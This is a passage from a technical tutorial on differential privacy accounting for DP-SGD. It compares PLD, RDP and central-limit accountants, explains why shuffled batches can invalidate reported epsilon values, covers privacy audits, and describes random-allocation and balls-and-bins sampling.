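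Apart from floating-point error, the inaccuracy comes from rounding a continuous distribution to a finite grid and cutting off its tails. *Connect the Dots* (2022) distinguishes approximations that overestimate delta from those that underestimate it. A privacy guarantee needs an overestimate, and comparing it with an underestimate shows how large the error could be. Gopi and colleagues shift the grid so that the rounded distribution keeps its original mean. The rounding errors of the T steps then mostly cancel, which allows a much coarser grid, with spacing proportional to 1/√T instead of 1/T. In their tests on DP-SGD, the upper and lower bounds almost coincided.

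For the running example, numerical integration of the exact distribution gives an epsilon of about 1.8, compared with 2.1 from RDP. This reduction comes from the calculation alone, with no change to training. The trainer can use the difference to add less noise or train for longer. Gopi and colleagues estimate that reducing epsilon from 2 to 1 can allow about four times as many passes over the data within the same privacy budget.

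For independently sampled batches under add/remove adjacency, RDP and PLD accounting analyze the same pair of distributions, so the PLD result is always at least as good. Bok found an exception for fixed-size batches under replacement adjacency, where RDP can use a more favorable pair of distributions and gives a lower epsilon in some settings.

*Monte Carlo accounting* estimates delta by simulation instead. It draws many random outputs from P and averages the expression above. Dong and Özgür give the number of draws as around ln(1/delta)/delta, or roughly a million for the running example. The result is random, so it needs a verification step before it counts as a guarantee. Poisson subsampling rarely requires Monte Carlo accounting, but the method is valuable for sampling schemes whose steps are not independent.

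### The central-limit approximation

The sum of many small independent quantities is close to normal, and if the total privacy loss were exactly normal, the run would satisfy Gaussian differential privacy. Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, use this to approximate the whole run by a single number:

mu ≈ q·√(T·(exp(1/sigma²) − 1)).

The expression under the root comes from the variance of the likelihood ratio. In one step, when the record is absent, this variance is q²·(exp(1/sigma²) − 1), and summing it over T steps gives mu².

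In the running example, exp(1) − 1 is 1.718, so mu ≈ 0.01·√1,718 ≈ 0.41. The usual conversion from mu then gives an epsilon of about 1.6. The formula can be computed on a pocket calculator, and it makes the effect of each setting easy to see. Doubling q doubles mu, and so does quadrupling the number of steps.

However, 1.6 is only an approximation, and here it is too low. The likelihood ratio in one step is strongly skewed, because small decreases are common and large increases are rare. Its skewness is about 6.2, and the sum over 1,000 steps still has a skewness of about 0.2. This skew has little effect near the middle of the distribution, but a delta of 0.00001 depends on the tail, about four standard deviations out.

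The last column below applies the central-limit formula to the settings of three published examples for comparison. Lebeda and colleagues computed a tight epsilon for 10,000 steps with a low sampling rate. The documentation for JAX Privacy's *jax_privacy.accounting* works through a run with large batches and more noise. Chua and colleagues examined a single pass over the data with very little noise.

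| Run | q | sigma | T | delta | Tight epsilon | Central-limit epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAX Privacy | 0.1 | 3 | 512 | 0.000001 | 3.77 | 3.67 |
| Running example | 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Lebeda and colleagues | 0.001 | 0.8 | 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Chua and colleagues | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.000001 | 1.96 | 0.29 |

The approximation is good when sigma is large and very poor when sigma is small. In the last row, it understates epsilon by a factor of almost seven. The error remains even with many steps, because each record is sampled only about once and the total privacy loss is far from normally distributed. For the same run, RDP gives an epsilon of 3.43, which is an overestimate and therefore safe.

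No value of mu describes a sampled step exactly. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) proves this with a dataset of one record, q = 1/2 and sigma = 1. A trainer who wants to report mu should therefore compute the full set of (epsilon, delta) pairs numerically and find the smallest mu that covers them all. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* recommends this non-asymptotic approach. For the running example, mu would have to be at least 0.46.

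### From a target epsilon to the noise multiplier

In practice, the trainer usually starts with a privacy target and needs to know how much noise to add. Solving the central-limit formula for sigma gives

sigma ≈ 1/√(ln(1 + mu²/(q²·T))).

In the running example, a target of epsilon = 1 corresponds to mu = 0.268. Since q²T is 0.1, sigma ≈ 1/√(ln 1.718) ≈ 1.36. For a target of epsilon = 2, mu is 0.5 and sigma is about 0.89. Halving epsilon from 2 to 1 therefore requires only about 50% more noise.

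These values are good starting points but slightly too low, because the formula understates the privacy loss. The final value should come from using a tight accountant to search for the sigma that meets the target epsilon. Epsilon falls as sigma rises, so the program can use bisection, starting with one sigma that is too small and one that is too large, testing the midpoint, and repeatedly halving the interval. Google's dp_accounting library uses this method. In a worked example from JAX Privacy's documentation, with q = 0.1, 512 steps, epsilon = 1 and delta = 0.000001, the tight accountant gives sigma = 9.66, while the central-limit formula gives about 9.6.

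The effect of sigma on mu, and so on epsilon, differs between large and small sigma. When sigma is well above 1, exp(1/sigma²) − 1 is close to 1/sigma², so mu ≈ q·√T/sigma, and halving the noise roughly doubles mu. Below 1, the exponential grows quickly, and halving the noise much more than doubles mu. With the running example's q and T, the formula gives mu = 0.17 at sigma = 2, 0.41 at sigma = 1 and 2.3 at sigma = 0.5.

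Lebeda and colleagues show the same change in exact calculations for 10,000 steps. The noise needed for a fixed epsilon is roughly proportional to q at high sampling rates but falls much more slowly at low rates, where smaller batches reduce the noise little further. The transition comes at a sigma slightly below 1. The running example is close to this transition, which is another reason not to rely on the central-limit value there.

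### Software in 2026

Three open-source libraries cover most needs. Google's dp_accounting does only the accounting. The user describes the run as a combination of events, such as Gaussian noise, sampling and repetition, and passes this description to a PLD or an RDP accountant. According to the library's *Privacy Accountant* page, the PLD accountant is generally tight but sometimes slow, while the RDP accountant is faster but not tight in general. For a plain DP-SGD run, there is little reason to choose RDP.

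*JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) also handles training, with components for drawing batches, clipping, adding noise and testing the result. Random batches vary in size, which slows down compiled code, so the library can pad them with dummy records that have no effect on training. Its privacy accounting builds on dp_accounting and supports truncated batches.

With the two libraries together, the running example takes a few lines:

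```
import dp_accounting
from jax_privacy import accounting

run = accounting.dpsgd_event(
    noise_multiplier=1.0, iterations=1000, sampling_prob=0.01)
acct = dp_accounting.pld.PLDAccountant()
acct.compose(run)
print(acct.get_epsilon(target_delta=1e-5))

sigma = dp_accounting.calibrate_dp_mechanism(
    dp_accounting.pld.PLDAccountant,
    lambda s: accounting.dpsgd_event(s, 1000, sampling_prob=0.01),
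    target_epsilon=1.0, target_delta=1e-5)
```

The first part computes epsilon for sigma = 1, and the second finds the sigma needed for epsilon = 1.

Opacus is the usual choice for PyTorch. Its documentation lists an RDP accountant, a Gaussian accountant based on the central-limit approximation, and a function that finds the noise multiplier. Lebeda and colleagues also used a PLD accountant from the same library. Opacus displays a warning that the Gaussian accountant can underestimate the privacy loss, so that accountant is best avoided for reported results.

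Mistakes are possible even with a well-known library. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, tested 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus, and found 13 violations of their privacy guarantees. Their tool runs a program on two adjacent datasets with identical randomness and checks for values that differ when they should match, or that differ by more than the declared sensitivity. They argue that most privacy bugs, such as a sensitivity that is too low or noise on the wrong scale, are in the code around the basic noise mechanisms rather than in the mechanisms themselves. A correct accountant still gives the wrong epsilon if the sigma it receives is not the one used in training.

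### Errors that appear only after composition

A guarantee for add/remove adjacency has to hold in both directions. In the remove direction, P is the mixture and Q is the plain normal distribution, as in the calculations above. In the add direction, they are swapped. For one sampled step and any epsilon of at least zero, the remove direction has the larger delta. Lebeda and colleagues prove that the add direction can have the larger delta with as few as two steps. They also found that some accountants were built on the assumption that this never happens.

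Their simplest counterexample publishes a noisy bit. The true bit is 1 if the sampled data contain the record in question and 0 if they do not, and the mechanism reports it correctly with probability 3/4. The sampling rate is 1/2. If the record is not in the dataset, the output is 0 with probability 3/4. If it is, the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Running the mechanism once and then twice gives these values of delta:

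| | epsilon = 0.29 | epsilon = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| One run, remove | 0.167 | 0.000 |
| One run, add | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Two runs, remove | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| Two runs, add | 0.229 | 0.063 |

After two runs, the add direction gives the larger delta at the smaller epsilon, and the remove direction does at the larger epsilon. An accountant that checked only the remove direction would report a delta of 0.167 at epsilon = 0.29 instead of the true value, 0.229.

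Outputs with a negative privacy loss also matter. They don't affect delta in a single-step run, but in a longer run they partly cancel the positive losses from other steps. A worst case must therefore be the worst over the entire privacy loss distribution, including negative values. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) makes the same point that a pair of distributions that is worst only at the target epsilon gives no guarantee after composition.

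The solution is to combine all the steps separately for each direction and report the larger delta, as Google's library does. Taking the worse direction at each step before combining the steps is also valid, but it gives a looser bound. For Gaussian noise, Lebeda and colleagues conjecture that the remove direction is always worse, and a search over a wide range of settings found no counterexample. The error has therefore probably not affected many DP-SGD results. Until someone proves the conjecture, checking both directions is a precaution that takes little computation.

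Replacement adjacency requires a different pair of distributions. Lebeda and colleagues prove that, for Poisson subsampling, the worst case compares the mixture of N(0, sigma²) and N(1, sigma²) with the mixture of N(0, sigma²) and N(−1, sigma²). The same central-limit argument then gives

mu ≈ q·√(2T·(exp(1/sigma²) − exp(−1/sigma²))).

For the running example, mu is about 0.69 under replacement, which gives an epsilon of about 2.8, compared with an epsilon of 1.6 under add/remove. Switching from add/remove to replacement would double mu without sampling, but here it increases mu by a factor of only 1.65. As before, a tight accountant would give an epsilon somewhat above 2.8.

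A smaller difficulty is that the number of records, n, is private under add/remove adjacency, because it reveals whether one more person is in the dataset. Setting q = 500/n therefore uses private data before training begins. Lebeda and colleagues suggest using a private estimate of n instead. With Poisson subsampling, the trainer can also avoid the problem by fixing q = 0.01 and the divisor b = 500 in advance, based on the approximate size of the dataset. If the dataset has 49,000 records, the average batch has 490 and the gradient estimate is 2% too small, but the privacy guarantee is unchanged.

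## Shuffled and fixed-order batches: why the reported privacy can be wrong

The epsilon of 1.8 for the running example holds only if the training code draws its batches by Poisson subsampling. Most training code instead shuffles the records, cuts the shuffled list into batches of equal size and uses each batch once per pass. Shuffling avoids random access to data too large for memory, and equal batches suit compilers that build a program for a fixed input size.

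Even Abadi and colleagues shuffled in practice, and Chua and colleagues quote them as assuming independent picks "for ease of analysis". Many later papers have also trained on shuffled batches and reported the epsilon for Poisson subsampling. In the running example, that could mean reporting an epsilon of 1.8 when the best provable guarantee is about 18.

### Batches in a fixed order

The simplest case to analyze has no randomness in the batches. Suppose the trainer splits the file, in stored order, into 100 batches of 500 records and reuses these batches in every pass. An attacker may then know which batch holds the target record.

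In one pass, the target contributes to a single gradient sum. With C = 1 it changes that sum by at most 1, and the noise has standard deviation sigma, so the release is (1/sigma)-GDP. The other 99 sums reveal nothing more about the target, because they depend on it only through earlier noisy sums that the attacker already has. By the square-root rule, E passes together are mu-GDP with

mu = √E/sigma.

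For ten passes with sigma = 1, mu is 3.16 and epsilon is about 18. A Poisson run gives the same figure if the attacker knows which ten batches contained the record. To bring epsilon back to 1.8, the trainer would have to raise sigma to about 6.9.

The formula does not depend on the batch size or the number of records. Larger fixed batches therefore leave epsilon unchanged. They reduce the noise in each averaged gradient, but also the number of steps per pass.

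The formula assumes zero-out adjacency. Removing the first record from the file would instead move every later record up one place and could change all 100 batches. Under replacement adjacency, mu doubles to 6.3 and epsilon rises to about 46.

### Shuffling is never worse than a fixed order

For any permutation, a shuffled run is a fixed-order run on rearranged data, so it satisfies the inequality that defines differential privacy with the same epsilon and delta as the fixed-order run. Averaging over all permutations preserves the inequality. The guarantee mu = √E/sigma therefore also holds for shuffled batches, whether the trainer shuffles once or before every pass.

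A trainer who cannot change the shuffling code can safely report the fixed-order guarantee. Shuffling might allow a stronger one, because the attacker no longer knows which batch contains the target example. Some proven bounds give credit for this, but Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, found that for many DP-SGD settings they are no better than the fixed-order guarantee.

### How other people's records reveal the target's batch

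Under Poisson subsampling, whether the target record is in a batch does not affect which other records are in it. When every batch has exactly b records, the target takes a place that another record would otherwise have filled. This changes the sum of the other records' gradients in the target's batch, which can help an attacker identify that batch.

Chua and colleagues built their example on this effect. Each record's gradient is a single number. The target's gradient is +1 if the record is real and 0 if it is a blank, and every other record's gradient is −1. A batch therefore sums to −b without the target, −b + 2 with a real target, and −b + 1 with a blank one.

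The attacker adds b to each noisy sum. The results are all centered on zero except one, which is centered on 2 or 1. The attacker doesn't know which result is the exception, but it is much easier to spot when it is centered on 2. If the other gradients could be −1,000 instead of −1, the target's batch would stand out by about 1,000 in either case, and shuffling would not hide which batch it was. Clipping rules out such gradients, but the effect is already large at −1.

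A simple attack is to answer "real" whenever any number in the list exceeds a threshold. Take a single pass of 10,000 steps with sigma = 0.4 and a threshold of 2.2. The attacker then answers "real" 31% of the time when the record is real and 0.15% of the time when it is a blank. At epsilon = 4, this requires a delta of at least

0.31 − e⁴ · 0.0015 ≈ 0.22.

With the best threshold, Chua and colleagues get a delta of 0.226 for shuffled batches. The fixed-order value is 0.244, so shuffling barely helps. Poisson subsampling with the same noise has a delta below 0.000012.

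Their best-known comparison also uses a single pass of 10,000 steps, with delta = 0.000001:

| sigma | epsilon, Poisson subsampling | epsilon, shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

In the first row, a fixed order gives about 11.00, almost the same as shuffling. In the second row, both epsilon values are small, but the one for Poisson subsampling still understates the privacy loss of a shuffled run by a factor of more than eight.

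The reported delta can also be too large. Chua and colleagues prove that, for large enough epsilon, Poisson subsampling has a larger delta than a fixed order, and therefore a larger delta than shuffling. A record can by chance enter far more batches than average under Poisson subsampling, whereas the other two methods use it exactly once per pass. This happens only at high epsilon, where the guarantee is weak anyway.

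All these figures for shuffling are lower bounds on the privacy loss. Chua and colleagues conjecture that their example is the worst case, but they have not proved it, so the figures cannot serve as a privacy guarantee.

### Several passes

*Scalable DP-SGD* extends the lower bound to several passes, with separate treatments for training that shuffles the data once and keeps that order and training that reshuffles before every pass.

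If the order stays the same, the target is always in the same batch position, and the attacker can average the E noisy sums for each position. This reduces the noise from sigma to sigma/√E. With S steps per pass and a threshold c, the chance that the attacker answers "real" is

1 − Phi((c − 2)√E/sigma) · Phi(c√E/sigma)^(S − 1)

if the record is real. If it is a blank, c − 1 replaces c − 2. For the running example, a threshold of 3.285 gives probabilities of about 0.000024 and 0.00000000000025. At delta = 0.00001, epsilon must then be at least 17.8, which is practically the fixed-order value. Shuffling once gives this run no measurable protection.

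With a new shuffle for every pass, the attacker can no longer average in this way. Chua and colleagues compute their lower bound for this case numerically, but a simple test gives a useful bound for the running example. The attacker answers "real" if at least four passes contain an adjusted sum above 4.1. The probability of that answer is about 0.00003 for a real record and 0.000000017 for a blank, so epsilon is at least 7.

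For sigma = 1 and delta = 0.00001, the running example therefore has these values of epsilon:

| Batches | After one pass | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson subsampling | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| New shuffle for every pass | 4.1 to 4.4 | 7 to 18 |
| One shuffle, then the same order | 4.1 to 4.4 | 18 |
| Fixed order | 4.4 | 18 |

Where the table gives a range, the lower end comes from an explicit attack and the upper end from the fixed-order guarantee. The true value for data reshuffled in every pass is certainly not 1.8, though it may be well below 18.

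### Does shuffling give better models?

The weaker guarantee of shuffled batches might be worth accepting if they produced much more accurate models. Chua and colleagues tested this on about 46 million online advertising records, training models to predict clicks. They used their lower bound to set the noise for shuffling, which gave it an advantage because a shuffled run with a proven guarantee would need at least that much noise.

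At epsilon = 5, Poisson subsampling still gave the better models, both for one pass and for five. With batches of 65,536 and epsilon ranging from 1 to 256, Poisson subsampling was better at low epsilon and shuffling slightly better at high epsilon. The two methods performed about equally well with the same sigma, so the choice of sampling method affected accuracy mainly through the amount of noise it required.

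Without privacy noise, shuffling did a little better. One likely reason is that a single pass of Poisson subsampling leaves about 37% of the records unused. This matters less over more passes. In the running example, about two of the 50,000 records remain unused on average after ten passes.

Batches of varying size are still inconvenient, and padding can bring a batch to a constant size only if it doesn't exceed a chosen maximum. Chua and colleagues randomly drop records from any larger batch and add a term to delta for the chance that this happens. In the running example, a maximum of 700 makes this term less than a trillionth. The data in that example also fit easily into memory, so there is little reason to shuffle them.

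### Measuring the leak with an audit

The lower bounds above come from an artificial dataset. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) uses a *privacy audit* to estimate how much shuffled training leaks with published settings and in real networks.

An audit runs the training algorithm many times, with the target record in some runs and a blank in the others. An attacker looks at the results and guesses which was which. Let alpha be the false alarm rate and beta the rate of missed detections. Differential privacy limits the detection rate, 1 − beta, to e^epsilon · alpha + delta, so

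epsilon ≥ ln((1 − beta − delta)/alpha).

The same inequality holds with alpha and beta swapped, and the audit uses the larger of the two lower bounds on epsilon. For example, the attack above has a 31% detection rate and a 0.15% false alarm rate, so epsilon is at least 5.3.

Since the measured rates are uncertain, the audit uses the upper ends of their 95% confidence intervals. Demonstrating a high epsilon therefore takes many runs. For example, after 1,000 runs with a blank and no false alarms, the false alarm rate could still be about 0.3%, so the audit cannot show an epsilon above roughly 5.8.

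Annamalai and colleagues first audited a simplified algorithm that adds up fixed numbers instead of gradients. They used the same dataset of −1s as Chua and colleagues but a stronger attack, based on the full likelihood ratio. For one pass of 100 steps with sigma = 1, as in the running example, they measured an epsilon of 4.01, compared with 0.73 for Poisson subsampling.

Their results approached the lower bounds of Chua and colleagues but did not exceed them, which shows that the simple threshold attack is close to the best one for that dataset. The audit tested no other datasets, so it provides little evidence for the conjecture that this one is the worst case.

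They then took the noise multiplier, steps per pass and number of passes from 101 settings in two papers on private image and language models. In about two thirds of these settings, the measured epsilon was substantially above the one for Poisson subsampling. The largest gap was for a BERT language model trained on sentence pairs, with sigma = 0.73 and 50 passes of 781 steps. Its published epsilon was 3, but the audit measured 12.7.

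That figure comes from running the BERT settings through the simplified algorithm, not from an attack on BERT. It shows that the claimed guarantee is false, but not that an attacker could extract anyone's data from the model. The worst-case epsilon may also be much higher than 12.7, because an audit with ten million observations cannot show an epsilon much above 15, and the fixed-order formula for these settings guarantees only an epsilon of about 87.

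The gap between the claimed and measured epsilon can almost disappear with more noise and fewer steps per pass. An image classifier trained with sigma = 3 and 11 steps per pass had a claimed epsilon of 6.24 and a measured epsilon of 6.39.

### Weaker attackers and larger batches

Annamalai and colleagues also audited real neural networks during a single pass of training, and the result depended heavily on what the attacker could do. The strongest attacker controlled every gradient in the dataset. A second inserted the target's gradient and, in every batch without the target, one gradient pointing in the opposite direction. A third inserted only the target's gradient. All three saw the noisy sum at every step.

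Annamalai and colleagues tested a small network that classified images of clothing. When the claimed epsilon was 1, they measured 3.46 for the second attacker with batches of 100, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. The attacker who inserted only the target's gradient never exceeded the claimed epsilon, even with the smaller batches.

Logistic regression on ordinary data should behave more like these milder cases. In the artificial dataset, all other gradients are identical, so only the added noise makes a batch's sum random. Real gradients also vary between records, and if their component along the target's direction has a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum over a batch of 500 has a standard deviation of about 2.2, which is more than the added noise at sigma = 1. An attacker who doesn't know which other records are in the batch would have trouble detecting the target amid this variation.

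So the running example with shuffled batches probably leaks much less than an epsilon of 18 allows. But this argument assumes ordinary data and a poorly informed attacker, and differential privacy is supposed to hold without such assumptions. Annamalai and colleagues advise against shuffling until someone proves tighter guarantees. That advice is sound for a convex model on a dataset of moderate size, where Poisson subsampling is easy.

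### Shuffles that don't shuffle properly

Code that appears to shuffle may do so only partially. TensorFlow's shuffle function, for instance, fills a buffer with the first records in the file, then repeatedly picks a record from the buffer at random and replaces it with the next one in the file. If the buffer is smaller than the dataset, records stay fairly close to their original positions.

If the running example used a buffer of 1,000 records, the first record in the file would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving the buffer at each draw. With batches of 500, it would have about a 92% chance of being in one of the first five batches. An attacker who knew its place in the file could ignore most of the other 95 batches.

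A second mistake is to form the batches first and then shuffle their order. Each batch then always contains the same consecutive records from the file. If the file is sorted by outcome, for example, whole batches consist of "yes" records and their gradient sums are easy to recognize. Annamalai and colleagues searched public code used for non-private training and found 290 files that batched before shuffling and about 10,800 that shuffled first.

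The audits of both mistakes used a dataset of 10,000 shopping records with batches of 100. The audit of partial shuffling shuffled each block of 1,000 records separately, a simpler scheme than TensorFlow's buffer.

| Claimed epsilon | Measured, full shuffle | Measured, blocks of 1,000 | Measured, batches formed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 1.12 | 1.86 |
| 0.4 | 1.80 | 2.51 | 3.06 |

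At a claimed epsilon of 0.1, forming the batches before shuffling leaks ten times as much as claimed, while the audit of a full shuffle found no violation. The difference narrows at higher epsilon, where even a full shuffle gives little protection. The fixed-order guarantee covers both mistakes, because averaging over permutations is valid for any random order chosen independently of the records' contents. It is the safest guarantee to report if nobody is sure what the data loader does.

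### How little noise is too little

The audits and numerical bounds apply to particular settings. In 2026, Ertan and van Dijk proved a more general limit in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*. It concerns the attacker's advantage, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. Guessing at random gives an advantage of zero. For one shuffled pass of M steps, either

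sigma ≥ 1/√(2 ln M),

or some attacker has an advantage of at least about

½ · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

The proof again uses an attacker who looks only at the largest value. After subtracting the other records' gradients and dividing by sigma, the attacker has M numbers. If the record is a blank, all M are standard normal noise, and the largest rarely exceeds √(2 ln M). If the record is real, one number is higher by 1/sigma. When sigma is below the limit, 1/sigma is greater than √(2 ln M), so pure noise rarely reaches it. The shifted number has at least an even chance of exceeding it.

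For M = 10,000, the limit on sigma is about 0.23. At that noise level, the attacker detects a real record about 54% of the time with a false alarm rate of about 8%. The theorem guarantees an advantage of at least 0.45. Because of the logarithm, adding steps lowers the limit only slightly, to 0.17 at 23 million steps.

Poisson subsampling has the same limit on sigma, but the guaranteed advantage is about 0.63 times as large. This is because a record has about a 37% chance of missing every batch in the pass, in which case the attacker has nothing to detect.

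A run can meet the limit without being private. Ertan and van Dijk applied the accounting method of Chua and colleagues to training on a dataset of 50,000 images, with batches of 128 and sigma at the limit, about 0.29. Epsilon was at least 19.5 after one shuffled pass and at least 219 after 25 passes. A trainer can use the limit to rule out values of sigma that are far too low, but not to choose a good one.

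The paper also presents the limit as a serious obstacle to accuracy, and it was one for the paper's neural networks. Clipping and noise at this level reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 82.2% to 43.4% after 25 passes. The limit is much less of a problem for logistic regression with few features. With 100 steps per pass, the limit in the running example is 0.33, a third of the sigma already used there. At the limit, the noise vector in an averaged gradient would have a typical length of 0.003.

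To prove a guarantee in the other direction, van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, had to change the sampling method. They assign each record independently to one random batch per pass, and prove that the attacker does little better than guessing if there are enough steps and enough noise. The proof requires sigma to be at least √(3/ln M), or 0.57 for M = 10,000. They also give a counterexample showing why the proof's worst-case argument does not apply to shuffling.

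All these results assume that the attacker sees every noisy update. The limit on sigma also assumes that the attacker knows the sum of the other records' gradients in each batch. An attacker who sees only the final model has far less information, which can allow a stronger guarantee for convex losses.

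## Sampling schemes with fixed participation or fixed batch size

Under Poisson subsampling, both the size of each batch and the number of batches each record enters are random. In the running example, the batch size averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 22, and it ranges from roughly 430 to 570 over 1,000 steps. Each record enters 10 batches on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. About 500 of the 50,000 records enter three batches or fewer, and about 160 enter 20 or more.

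Variable batch sizes are mainly an engineering problem, but uneven participation also weakens privacy. Random allocation fixes the number of times each record takes part, and truncation limits the batch size.

### Random allocation

Random allocation puts each record into exactly k of the T batches, chosen at random and independently for each record. In the running example, the program draws 10 different step numbers between 1 and 1,000 for each record before training starts. Batch sizes vary as much as under Poisson subsampling, but every record takes part exactly 10 times. Dong and Özgür call this scheme balanced iteration subsampling.

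The case k = 1 is called balls-and-bins sampling because each record lands in one random batch, like a ball thrown into one of T bins. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a replacement for shuffling. For several passes, a trainer can repeat the procedure with new random choices. Each record in the running example would then enter one of 100 batches in each of ten passes.

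Like balls-and-bins sampling, shuffling uses every record once per pass, but because its batches have equal sizes, the target's batch can be inferred from the other records' batches. Balls-and-bins sampling removes this leak by assigning each record to a batch independently. In the worst case, the attacker sees T noisy numbers and must decide whether all have mean 0 or one, at a random position, has mean 1. Chua and colleagues prove that, for the same noise, balls-and-bins sampling is at least as private as a shuffled or fixed order.

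Balls-and-bins sampling also suits data that a program can only read in sequence. In a conference talk on the work, Chua and colleagues (2025) suggested shuffling the data and cutting it into consecutive batches of random size. They also trained models to predict advertising clicks, using a single pass over the data. With equal noise, balls-and-bins sampling gave models about as good as those from shuffling and better than those from Poisson subsampling, which leaves many records unused in a single pass. The advantage over Poisson subsampling should shrink over ten passes.

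### Why a fixed number of uses helps

Random allocation is less random than Poisson subsampling, so one might expect it to give weaker privacy. Dong and Özgür show that the opposite is true when there is very little noise. Suppose the target record enters m batches. With sigma close to zero, the attacker can tell which batches these were, and the privacy loss is approximately

m/(2·sigma²) + √m·Z/sigma + ln p,

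where Z is a standard normal variable and p is the probability that the sampling scheme picks exactly this set of batches.

The terms are easy to compare at sigma = 0.1, although a run with so little noise would provide no useful privacy. Each use then adds 50 to the first term, or 500 for a record used ten times. The second term has a standard deviation of about 32. The third is about −54 for random allocation and −56 for Poisson subsampling, so the extra randomness of Poisson subsampling lowers the privacy loss by only 2. But the number of uses also varies under Poisson subsampling, which gives the first term a standard deviation of about 157. Delta depends on the upper tail of the privacy loss, where the record has by chance entered many batches.

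When the noise is large, the privacy loss depends mainly on the chance that the record is in any given batch. This chance is k/T for both schemes, so the difference between them becomes negligible. Dong and Özgür conclude that random allocation is optimal in both limits among all schemes in which each record draws its batches independently and enters k of them on average.

Real training runs lie between these limits, so Dong and Özgür also computed the noise required in more than 60 configurations from published work. Random allocation reduced sigma by up to 9.6%, with the largest reductions when epsilon was high relative to the number of uses per record. For 1,000 steps and ten uses per record, as in the running example, sigma fell by about 3%, from 1.22 to 1.18, at epsilon = 1.26. A similar improvement with sigma fixed at 1 would lower epsilon from 1.8 to about 1.7.

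Dong and Özgür did not train any models but relied on earlier findings that the two schemes produce equally good models for the same noise and the same average number of uses. In a logistic regression with 50,000 records, 3% less noise is a small gain that hardly justifies rewriting working code.

### Computing epsilon for random allocation

Accountants for Poisson subsampling combine independent steps, but under random allocation the steps depend on each other, because a record that has already entered ten batches can't enter another.

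Dong and Özgür use Monte Carlo accounting, which needs the likelihood ratio for each simulated run. If y₁, …, y_T are the noisy outputs, each step has the weight

w_t = exp((2y_t − 1)/(2·sigma²)).

The likelihood ratio for the whole run is the average, over all possible sets of k steps, of the product of the weights in the set. The running example has about 2.6 · 10²³ such sets, far too many to list. Dong and Özgür therefore define F(t, r) as the sum of the products over all ways of choosing r steps from step t onwards. Any such choice either omits step t or includes it, so

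F(t, r) = F(t+1, r) + w_t · F(t+1, r−1).

Working backwards from the last step gives the exact ratio after about T·k operations, or 10,000 in the running example.

A quick check lets the program skip this work for most simulated runs. The ratio cannot exceed the average weight raised to the power k, and if this upper bound is no more than e^epsilon, the run contributes nothing to delta. Even so, finding sigma took between 12 minutes and 12 hours on 16 to 32 processor cores, whereas a logistic regression of this size trains in seconds.

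Accounting with privacy loss distributions (PLDs) is faster, especially for k = 1, where the likelihood ratio is the average of the T weights. The accountant must compute the distribution of a sum of likelihood ratios, whereas ordinary PLD accounting adds their logarithms. Likelihood ratios can range from tiny to enormous, so an evenly spaced grid covering them all would need too many points.

Feldman and Shenfeld (2026), in *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT*, use a grid whose spacing doubles each time the ratio doubles. Points between consecutive powers of two are evenly spaced, so the fast Fourier transform works within each band. The program computes the sum by repeated doubling, which takes about seven rounds for 100 steps. In a demanding test on a distributed form of DP-SGD, it computed the distribution in 0.012 seconds. Their previous method typically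 needed more than an hour in such settings to compute epsilon to within 0.05.

For k above 1, the accountant treats the run as k separate allocations, each putting the record into one of T/k batches. The resulting bound is valid but slightly loose when a record is placed in ten of 1,000 batches. If the trainer instead assigns each record to one new random batch per pass, the calculation matches the actual procedure, so splitting the run adds no looseness. The table shows the sigma required in four of Dong and Özgür's configurations.

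| Steps | Uses per record | epsilon | Poisson, PLD | Random allocation, Monte Carlo | Random allocation, PLD | Random allocation, RDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 176 | 3 | 8 | 0.560 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.588 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 2.09 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.26 | 3.12 | 3.12 | 3.23 | 4.42 |
| 250 | 51 | 0.5 | 26.4 | 26.5 | 31.8 | 34.6 |

In the second row, which matches the running example in numbers of steps and uses, PLD accounting requires only 1% more noise than Monte Carlo. Rényi differential privacy (RDP) accounting is so loose that in all four rows it requires more noise than Poisson subsampling. In the last row, where each record is in a fifth of the batches, the PLD bound requires 20% more noise than Poisson subsampling. Dong and Özgür used the accountant as it stood in March 2026. The newer version rounds more accurately, so the gap may now be smaller.

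The true epsilon for random allocation is usually slightly below the one for Poisson subsampling, but *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* shows that a Poisson accountant is valid for random allocation only in some calculations. In the remove direction, the Poisson RDP values are safe at whole-number orders of 2 or more, but the Poisson PLD is not. Under Poisson subsampling, a record has a 37% chance of missing all 100 batches in a pass, so the likelihood ratio for that pass can never fall below 0.37. Random allocation has no such floor, so some rare outputs are stronger evidence that the record is absent, and a Poisson accountant leaves them out when it combines several passes.

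### A formula for balls-and-bins sampling

Numerical accountants give an answer for one setting at a time. van Dijk and Ertan instead derive a formula for a single pass of M steps with balls-and-bins sampling. It limits the attacker's advantage, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, to a small multiple of

mu = √((exp(1/sigma²) − 1)/(M − 1)).

For sigma = 1, limiting the advantage to 0.01 takes about 1.14 million steps, or more than 11 million records at ten records per batch. In the running example, a pass has only 100 steps, so the formula gives a limit above 1, which is uninformative because the advantage cannot exceed 1.

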